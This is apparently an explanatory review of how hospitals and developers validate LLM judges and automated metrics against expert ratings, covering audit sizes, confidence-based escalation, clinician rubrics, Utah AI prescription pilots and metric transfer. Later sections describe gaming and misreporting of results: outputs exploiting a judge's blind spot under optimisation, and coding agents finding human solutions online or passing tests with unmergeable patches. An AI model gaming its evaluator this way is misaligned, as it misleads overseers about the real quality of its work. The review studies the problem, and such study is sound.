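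An audit of 500 replies is big enough to expose a useless judge. If a judge flagged a tenth of the replies at random, it would leave 90 harmful ones unflagged, and experts would almost certainly find some of them in the audit. But estimating the number missed to within 50% of its true value would take an audit of about 3,900 replies. Experts would then be reading about half of all replies, including the flagged ones. A hospital that sends 10,000 replies a month could get similar precision by auditing 500 a month for a year, as long as neither the system nor the judge changed during the year.

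The hospital can also change how readily the judge flags a reply. The table compares three possible settings.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Replies experts read | Harmful replies missed | Chance that an audit of 500 finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 97% | 357 | 40 | 12% |
| 80% and 90% | 1,070 | 20 | 32% |
| 95% and 80% | 2,075 | 5 | 72% |

A better screen misses fewer harmful replies, so the audit has to be larger to measure how many remain. At least part of the audit should be random. Misses are probably more common among replies that the judge nearly flagged, but auditing only those would overlook the judge's blind spots. In the counselling study, every judge gave every answer the lowest possible toxicity score, so the toxic answers were no closer to being flagged than the others. The hospital can also use the random part of the audit, along with the flagged replies, to estimate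 the overall rate of harm. Mixing the audited replies with the flagged ones, without labels, would keep experts from reading the audited ones less suspiciously.

### Letting the judge decide only when it is sure

Another option is for the judge to handle the cases it is confident about and escalate the rest. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to set the confidence threshold so that the judge's decisions carry a statistical guarantee. Their judge picks the better of two outputs and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. It decides only if its confidence is at least $\lambda$, which the method chooses so that

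$$P(\text{judge agrees with the human majority} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The user sets $\alpha$, the rate of disagreement they will accept. The method needs a few hundred pairs people have already labelled. It starts with a very strict threshold and calculates how high the judge's true rate of disagreement could plausibly be. It keeps lowering the threshold until that upper limit exceeds $\alpha$.

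Suppose the target is at least 90% agreement, so the judge may disagree with people on at most 10% of the pairs it decides. People have labelled 500 pairs. The judge's confidence is at least 0.95 on 200 of them, and it disagrees with people on 12 of those (6%). Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 8.8%, which is within the limit. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 would let the judge decide 300 pairs, with 27 disagreements (9%), but the true rate could then be as high as 11.5%. The threshold therefore stays at 0.95, and the judge decides 40% of the pairs.

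Allowing for chance makes a large difference. In 1,000 repetitions on pairs of summaries, setting GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate alone met the 90% target only 47.5% of the time. The full method, which is designed to allow failure in one run out of ten, met it 90.8% of the time. It also worked when the labelled pairs came from different chatbots than the test pairs.

Many cases remain undecided, however. The judges decided 55.7% of the summary pairs with a target of 90%, and 63.2% of the chatbot conversation pairs with a target of 85%. Jung and colleagues escalate undecided cases from a cheap model to stronger ones, not to people, so a hospital would have to add a clinician as the last step. For 10,000 pairs of summaries, the clinician would have about 4,400 to judge. Newer models would probably leave fewer, since these results come from GPT-4 and weaker judges.

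The number of cases the judge can decide depends on how well its confidence predicts agreement. GPT-4 was overconfident when asked to state its confidence directly. Jung and colleagues instead prompted it several times, each time with examples of a different person's choices, and averaged the results. On one set of chatbot answers, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 22 percentage points to 10.

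The guarantee covers only average agreement with a human majority across the cases the judge decides, so the judge can still fail on a particular kind of case. This is a serious gap when harm is rare. If a hospital used the same method to decide whether replies are safe, and 1% were harmful, a judge that confidently approved every reply would meet a 95% target, escalate nothing and miss every harmful reply.

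The hospital could instead ask for a guarantee that the judge confidently approves no more than 10% of the harmful replies. At the same level of confidence, this takes at least 22 known harmful replies, none of which the judge has approved, so the hospital would probably need to add harmful examples on purpose.

People also tend to disagree more about escalated cases. In the chatbot conversations, an average of 90.2% of people sided with the majority on pairs that the judges decided, compared with 81.5% on pairs that the judges left undecided. A single clinician's verdict is therefore less dependable on an escalated case than on an ordinary one, and a second reader may be worth the cost.

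### Experts write the criteria and software applies them

An expert can write down once what a good output for a particular case must contain, and a judge can then apply those criteria to every new version of a system. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested this approach on Hyperscribe, which turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's chart. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, two for each of 823 cases.

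For each rubric, a clinician compared three to five notes on the same consultation, picked the best and the worst, and wrote weighted criteria (typically five). An LLM judge then used the rubric to score each of these two notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score exceeded the worst note's highest score.

On the accepted rubrics, the median gap between the best and worst notes was 82.9%, which the paper presents as evidence that the rubrics capture the clinicians' judgement. Part of that gap is due to selection, because only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics the clinicians created passed the test, which excluded rubrics that failed to separate the notes. One clinician described the effort to separate similar notes as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference".

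The researchers also had OpenAI's o3 write a rubric for each case from the same material. They used all three rubrics to rank ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. The table gives the range of median taus between the rankings.

| Versions of Hyperscribe | Median score of the notes | Two clinicians' rubrics (tau) | A clinician's and o3's rubric (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 83% to 84% | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
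| 5 to 7 | 94% to 95% | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

For the later versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. Shah and colleagues attribute part of this to "ceiling compression", in which scores bunch near the maximum as the notes improve. At least a quarter of the notes from the later versions scored 100%. This bunching lowered the agreement between clinicians' rubrics, just as a lack of variation did for the radiologists who rated correctness, so o3 had a lower level of agreement to match than before.

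Ceiling compression can't explain why o3's agreement with the clinicians rose slightly, and the paper attributes the rise to improvement in the LLM's rubrics. But according to the paper, o3 wrote 823 rubrics, one per case, so the same rubrics must have scored all seven versions, and the change must have been in the notes. Perhaps the later notes differed mainly in completeness and repetition, which every rubric had to cover. If so, o3's rubrics could fall behind again on notes with other faults, as they did on the earlier versions.

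The same LLM judge also applied all the rubrics, and no clinician ranked the ten notes by hand. If the judge missed an error, it could have missed it under all three rubrics, and the agreement figures would not show this.

Clinicians' rubrics cost far more than a model's, but the difference matters less when the rubrics are reused. At US$100 an hour, an accepted clinician's rubric cost about $29.50, compared with $0.02 for one by o3. Counting all 919 hours the clinicians spent, each rubric the study used cost about $56. Each of those rubrics scored 70 notes, so the clinicians' time cost about 80 cents per score, and using the same rubrics to score each new version of the software lowers that figure. A hospital that tests its system often can afford clinicians' rubrics for a good number of cases.

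Shah and colleagues recommend LLM-written rubrics for frequent routine tests and clinicians' rubrics as the standard for checking them. This is sensible, although they don't say how many of each a hospital needs. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study and employs several of the researchers. The rubrics cover only whether a note records the consultation faithfully, not whether the care was good. Even for that task, the clinicians found patients' emotions among the hardest things to write criteria for, which suggests that the manner of a reply would be hard to cover too.

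Case-specific rubrics work best on a fixed set of test cases. For the 84-year-old who stopped her blood pressure tablets, a clinician could require the reply to mention her recent falls. That criterion would help test every future version of the system, but it would be no use for the next patient's message. An LLM could write a new rubric for each message at two cents apiece, but those rubrics would lack an expert's knowledge of the patient, so live replies still need screening and audits.

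### How one team used its experts

How much work experts will tolerate can determine how cases are divided between them and the machine before anyone has done the statistics. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at a US university that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers worked alongside the three developers for 12 weeks.

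The developers first asked teaching experts to rate the chatbot's replies, but reading each conversation, deciding which criteria applied, and justifying each rating soon proved too tedious. The developers then rated the replies themselves, because they thought they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. They also used an LLM judge to compare their chatbot with a standard GPT model, and adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the human ratings.

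The experts' main contribution to the evaluation was therefore the criteria, which they revised in three 90-minute workshops with two experts each. The workshops took nine hours of expert time in total, and all the later scores depended on the resulting criteria. Some experts found it hard to remember that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot. They also couldn't change a criterion and immediately see how the judge's scores changed, so they made mostly minor edits. One expert suggested editing the criteria live, which seems an easy way to get more out of the same hours.

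The developers' method of choosing criteria would be risky in a hospital. The technical lead told Szymanski and colleagues, "If most of the scores are perfect, maybe that criterion is not important." This makes sense for comparing two chatbots, since a criterion that both always meet can't distinguish them. But a good system should nearly always meet a criterion such as "does not recommend a dangerous dose", and if that criterion were dropped, the evaluation would no longer flag the rare reply that fails it. Perfect scores can also mean that the judge can't detect the fault. The study covers only one small team outside medicine, so it can't show how common these choices are.

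### Review that tapers off

Experts can also start by checking every case, then check fewer as the system builds a track record. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, so its decisions are easier to check than free text.

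ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case with an escalation or side effect. To move to the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

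A sample of 100 patients is enough to reveal a poor system but too small to confirm a good one. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be from 89% to 98%. A system with a true rate of 90% would reach the target of 95 only about 6% of the time, but one with a true rate of exactly 95% would miss it nearly 40% of the time.

The absence of serious adverse events in the first stage is weaker evidence. Physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before it reaches the patient, so a clean record reflects both the system and the physicians. Even if physicians stopped nothing, a system that seriously harmed one patient in 200 would get through the first 100 without an incident about 61% of the time. The second stage is the first to test the system alone, and 500 patients without an incident would rule out a rate of serious harm above about 0.6%. That limit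 may be low enough for mild acne but would not be for a drug that can kill.

The agreement target also depends on how the physicians review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes only one physician in the first stage. If two physicians each chose a treatment independently, the evaluators could measure how often they agreed. If they differed on 10% of patients, even an ideal system could match them only 95% of the time on average. Approving a treatment the system has already proposed is easier than choosing one, so agreement may be high simply because the proposal seems acceptable. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations.

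In the third stage, the monthly sample could be slow to reveal a new fault. If the system issued 200 prescriptions a month, a physician would review 20, and a fault that affected 5% of prescriptions would be absent from the sample 36% of the time. The extra reviews of side effects would help, but only with faults that patients notice.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has a better rule for tapering physician review. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew that class on its own, and about 10% of renewals after that. A good record with one class therefore can't hide problems with another. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommended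 renewals in the first five months, which would fall short of Nolla's 95% target.

Doctronic's own physicians did those reviews, although the state has started an independent one. Nolla's chief medical adviser is also one of the physicians overseeing its pilot. Nolla's contract with the state, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lets the company share patient data with outside auditors vetted by the office. Those auditors could check whether Nolla's physicians approve too readily.

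Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft Utah legislation from November 2026 under which "meaningful review" requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. By this definition, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot includes meaningful review. Later checks can reveal a fault in time to protect other patients, but only after a patient has received the wrong prescription.

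## Why a validated score can fail on a new model, task or field

When a hospital tests an automated metric against its clinicians, the result describes the replies the clinicians rated. A metric transfers if it agrees with experts about as well on other outputs. Every hospital that uses a validated metric relies on some transfer, because experts can't rate replies the system hasn't written yet. The metric is more likely to fail to transfer when a new model writes the replies, when developers start optimising the score, or when the task depends on something the score never measured.

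### Law exams answered by people and by LLMs

Agreement between human and automated graders can differ between two sets of answers to the same questions. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 German law exam cases, in which candidates apply statutes to a set of facts. For each case, it selected one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI, and one by an LLM. Three human graders marked each of the 45 solutions out of 100 without knowing its origin, and GPT-5.4-mini marked them with the same rubric.

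| Judge compared with the graders | 30 solutions by people | 15 solutions by LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the graders' average | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average difference in marks | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Graders it won against in the alternative annotator test | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

By the rules of that test, the judge could replace a grader for the first set of solutions but not for the second.

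Agreement often falls because the outputs have become more alike. Suppose an expert and a judge both mark the true quality of a reply plus some random error. If quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma_Q$ and each scorer's error one of $\sigma_E$, their marks correlate at

$$r = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

If two scorers each make errors of 5 marks and the quality of replies varies by 10, the correlation between their marks is 0.80. If a better system writes only good replies, whose quality varies by 3, the correlation drops to 0.26, even though neither scorer has become less accurate and the typical gap between their marks is unchanged. The same effect, called ceiling compression, lowered the agreement between clinicians' rubrics for consultation notes.

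It doesn't explain the law results. The LLMs' solutions varied a great deal, with average human marks from 20 for Llama 4 to 78 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The graders agreed about as well on them (single-grader ICC 0.69) as on the solutions people wrote without AI (0.71), and better than on those people wrote with AI (0.46). The gap between the judge's marks and the graders' also widened.

The small sample explains part of the drop. With 15 solutions, a measured correlation of 0.64 is compatible with a true correlation from 0.19 to 0.87. The alternative annotator test is also hard to pass, because each grader had marked only 7 to 11 solutions. Claude Opus 4.7, one of five other judges in the study, did at least as well as one grader on seven of nine solutions, but that wasn't enough for a win under the test.

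Nagl and colleagues point out that all six judges failed on the LLMs' solutions and see this as part of a broad pattern. The underlying comparisons support this interpretation for five of the judges, but not for Opus. Averaged over the five graders, Opus did at least as well as the grader on 64% of the LLMs' solutions, compared with 54% of the people's.

An LLM judge can be more lenient on LLMs' work than on people's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks were 6.8 points higher than the graders' on people's solutions and 18.2 points higher on LLMs' solutions. Subtracting the leniency measured on people's work from all its marks would still leave the LLMs' marks about 11 points too high. Four other judges shifted in the same direction, but by smaller amounts that could be due to chance. GPT-5.4-mini hardly shifted at all.

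On some of the rubric's ten criteria, GPT-5.4-mini gave all 15 LLM solutions the same mark. A correlation cannot be calculated for those criteria, because the formula divides by the spread of each scorer's marks and GPT-5.4-mini's spread is zero. Only the graders' marks can show whether the solutions really were equal on a criterion or GPT-5.4-mini was unable to tell them apart, as probably happened with demographic bias in Rwanda.

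### Faults that remain in a better system

A judge can also become less useful when the system improves, even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose it catches 90% of replies that name the wrong drug but only 20% of those that leave out a follow-up appointment. If a new model makes far fewer mistakes with drugs and just as many with appointments, the judge will catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

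| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with the wrong drug | 80 | 10 |
| Replies without a follow-up appointment | 20 | 20 |
| Bad replies caught | 76 of 100 | 13 of 30 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 76% | 43% |

The judge's flags fall by 83%, but the bad replies fall by only 70%, so the improvement looks larger than it is. A hospital that still used the judge's old sensitivity would estimate about 17 bad replies from the 13 flags, when there are 30.

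When developers use a judge's flags to decide what to fix, they repair the faults it detects and leave the others. The judge's sensitivity to the remaining faults is therefore likely to fall with each round of repairs.

### Optimising the score

Selecting or training on a score does more damage, because it favours outputs that the judge overrates. Suppose a judge marks replies from 0 to 100. It marks 99% of them correctly, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 90. The other 1% are no better or worse on average, but they contain a reassuring phrase that makes the judge give them 100. In a random validation sample, this judge's marks would correlate with true quality at 0.97.

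A developer now has the system write several replies to each message and sends the one with the highest mark.

| Replies to choose from | Average mark of the reply sent | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 45 |
| 4 | 73 | 71 |
| 10 | 84 | 78 |
| 100 | 96 | 61 |
| 500 | 100 | 45 |

Picking the highest-marked of a few replies improves quality, because the phrase is rare and the judge is otherwise accurate. With 100 replies, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase, and a reply that contains it always wins. With 500, the winning reply is about as good as one picked at random, even though the judge's marks are at their highest.

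Training a model on a judge's marks can have the same effect as choosing among a very large number of replies, because it makes whatever earns high marks more common. Trying many prompts and keeping the one with the best average is a weaker form of selection. A validation study done before either is of little help. A random sample of 100 replies would include the phrase about once, and an expert could easily dismiss it as a quirk. If each reply sent were the highest-marked of 100, the phrase would appear in about 63% of them, and an expert who read ten would almost certainly notice it. Experts therefore need to read a sample of the replies that remain after optimisation.

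Scores can also rise because a system has found the answers. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, excluded runs in which coding agents had searched the web and found the human solution to their problem. A related problem is contamination, where a model has already seen the test's answers in its training data. Baker's *Passing tests are not enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited contamination and flaws in the test design as reasons to stop using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, to measure progress at the frontier.

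METR argues that raising such scores may encourage more of this behaviour without making the systems more useful. This prediction is reasonable given the arithmetic above, but the study included no model training to test it.

### Code that passes its tests

Software development is a good case for seeing how much a score can leave out, because automated tests are about as objective as a metric gets. They run the code and check whether it does what it should, but a project's maintainers also care whether other people can read the code and change it later.

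The *Research Update* covered 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches (proposed code changes), four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one had a fault in its main function that the projects' tests had missed. The reviewers estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours.

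Four patches are too few to give more than weak evidence about patches that pass, even though none of the four was ready to merge. If half of all passing patches were ready to merge, about 6% of random samples of four would still contain none that were ready. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) fixed both problems. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of them had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years ago, and would have accepted only 68% of them.

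METR uses that 68% as the benchmark for the AI patches. Based on its published averages, maintainers accepted roughly 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, a little over half the rate for the human ones. METR therefore says that about half of the passing patches would not be merged. The true share could be higher, because dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch by mistake, and because METR told them to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier review.

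The result covers patches that agents submitted after one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may write code that maintainers like better.

Tests were much more reliable for rejecting patches than for accepting them. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found an acceptable patch for only one problem. A team can therefore discard failing patches automatically, but reviewers still need to check the ones that pass.

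The study also contains a real example of faults shifting to a kind that a metric doesn't measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, yet the share that also satisfied the maintainers hardly rose. Many of the newer model's patches failed only on code quality, which the tests don't check. Across all five models, the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' approval rate seemed to widen over time, but the trend was not significant at the 5% level. The estimated trend also fell from 9.6 to 4.1 percentage points a year when METR left out models that hadn't led the field at their release.

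### Insurance claims, literature reviews and interviews

Automated scores have done better in some other fields. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained a model to propose repairs from warranty claims, such as a complaint about a car's air conditioning. Human annotators scored how well each proposal matched the repair on record. The table compares how closely the metrics correlated with those scores and with the graders' marks in the law study.

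| Metric | Warranty repairs | Law exams |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.72 | 0.76 (people's solutions), 0.64 (LLMs') |
| Embedding similarity | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The two simpler metrics swap places between insurance and law. Repair descriptions are short, and two mechanics can describe the same repair in different words, which suits embeddings. A German law exam follows a fixed scheme and cites particular statutes, so a good solution shares many phrases with the model answer. The figure of 0.32 comes from only 22 solutions, and the studies used different kinds of correlation, so the exact values aren't comparable. Still, a team that picked its metric from the insurance results would have chosen badly for law. BLEU's 0.70 would also be a poor guide to medicine, where ROUGE-L, another overlap metric, had a correlation of only 0.11 with experts' accuracy scores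 for diagnoses.

The insurance task was unusually easy to automate because the annotators and the metrics both measured whether the output matched the record, not whether the recorded repair was the right one. The equivalent for patients' messages would be to compare each draft with the clinician's actual reply, but clinicians' replies to the same message have little in common.

A larger task can sometimes be split into questions of this kind. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated systems that search the literature and write the "related work" section of a research paper. An LLM judged separately whether one section was better organised than another, which facts were essential and which references a good section must cite. Eleven doctoral students in computer science answered the same questions and agreed with the LLM more than 70% of the time on each.

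The 70% agreement on references is moderate. The students named at least six important and six unimportant references per paper, so a guess would be right about half the time, which puts kappa at about 0.4. Errors of that size can average out when comparing systems over many papers.

Patel and colleagues later ran the evaluation on 200 papers from fields that included physics, biology and economics. The systems' scores followed much the same pattern, which shows that the software gives consistent results in other fields. They present this as confirmation that the benchmark generalises, but the human annotators were all computer scientists, so it is still unknown whether a biologist would agree about which references are essential in biology.

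Interpretations of interviews are harder to score because a good one goes beyond the speaker's words. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five LLMs write one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Trained evaluators rated 60 of the interpretations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored them with Amazon's ready-made criteria. One interviewer had exclaimed, "oh my god, that's a lot", which an LLM interpreted as astonishment. The evaluators gave that interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but Claude gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly stated the astonishment.

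The judge also gave 59 of the 60 interpretations full marks for coherence. Mismatched criteria are partly to blame, because Amazon's definition of faithfulness penalises unsupported additions, whereas the evaluators' rubric rewarded implied meaning. A judge given the evaluators' rubric might have done better.

Across the five models, the judge's ranking correlated with the evaluators' at 0.60, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Both rankings put the same two models at the bottom, and Han and colleagues conclude that such judges are suited to eliminating weak models. That advice is sensible, but this study is weak evidence for it. Two random rankings of five models would share the same bottom two one time in ten, and one of the bottom two here, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence, which simple software could detect.

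In these three fields, agreement was highest where the correct answer was on file and lowest where raters had to infer what someone meant. Judging appropriateness is more like rating the interviews than the warranty claims, because it depends on what a particular patient needs, and the message may only imply that.

### What to check again after a change

How much expert work a change requires depends on whether the existing ratings still apply.

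| What changed | Existing expert ratings | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | Still apply | Have the new judge score the replies that experts have already rated |
| The system's model, prompt or documents | Describe replies the system may no longer write | Have experts rate a fresh random sample |
| The patients, language or type of message | Don't cover the new cases | Have experts rate a sample of the new cases and report it separately |
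| A guideline or local rule | May be out of date | Update the rubric and have experts rate the affected replies again |
| The use of the score, such as from ranking systems to sending replies | Still apply, but may be too few | Recalculate agreement for the new purpose and add cases where needed |

Switching to a new judge is easy to overlook, though it is the change that takes the least work to check. In the law study, six judges ranked 12 LLMs in nearly the same order, and each of the other five correlated with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.92 or higher. But the share of solutions they passed ranged from 58% with Opus as the judge to 88% with Qwen 3.5. A law school could have replaced Opus with Qwen 3.5 and kept nearly the same ranking, but its pass rate would have risen by 30 percentage points. The new judge should be checked on rated replies that developers did not use to tune its prompt.

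After a change to the system, about 100 new expert ratings are enough to detect a large drop in the judge's agreement with experts. Suppose the judge used to agree with experts on 90% of replies, and the hospital investigates if they disagree on 16 or more of the 100 new ones. If agreement has fallen to 80%, the hospital has an 87% chance of detecting the drop. If agreement hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm is 4%. With 50 ratings and an investigation at ten or more disagreements, the chance of detecting the same drop is only 56%. The hospital needs about 100 ratings for each group it wants to check separately, so 100 ratings spread over five types of message are too few to show a problem with one of them.

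Choosing between an old judge and a new one on fresh replies takes less work. If both give the same verdict on 90 of 100 replies, experts need to read only the other ten to learn which judge agrees with them more often, because the 90 can't favour either judge. Reading those ten won't reveal mistakes that both judges make, so the hospital still needs experts to read a random sample of the 90.

When harm is rare, a random sample of this size is too small to test an alarm. The hospital can instead keep a collection of messages that led earlier versions of the system to write harmful replies, send them to each new version, and have experts read the replies. A new model may handle all of those messages well but fail on others, so the experts also need to write new messages aimed at the mistakes they expect from it.
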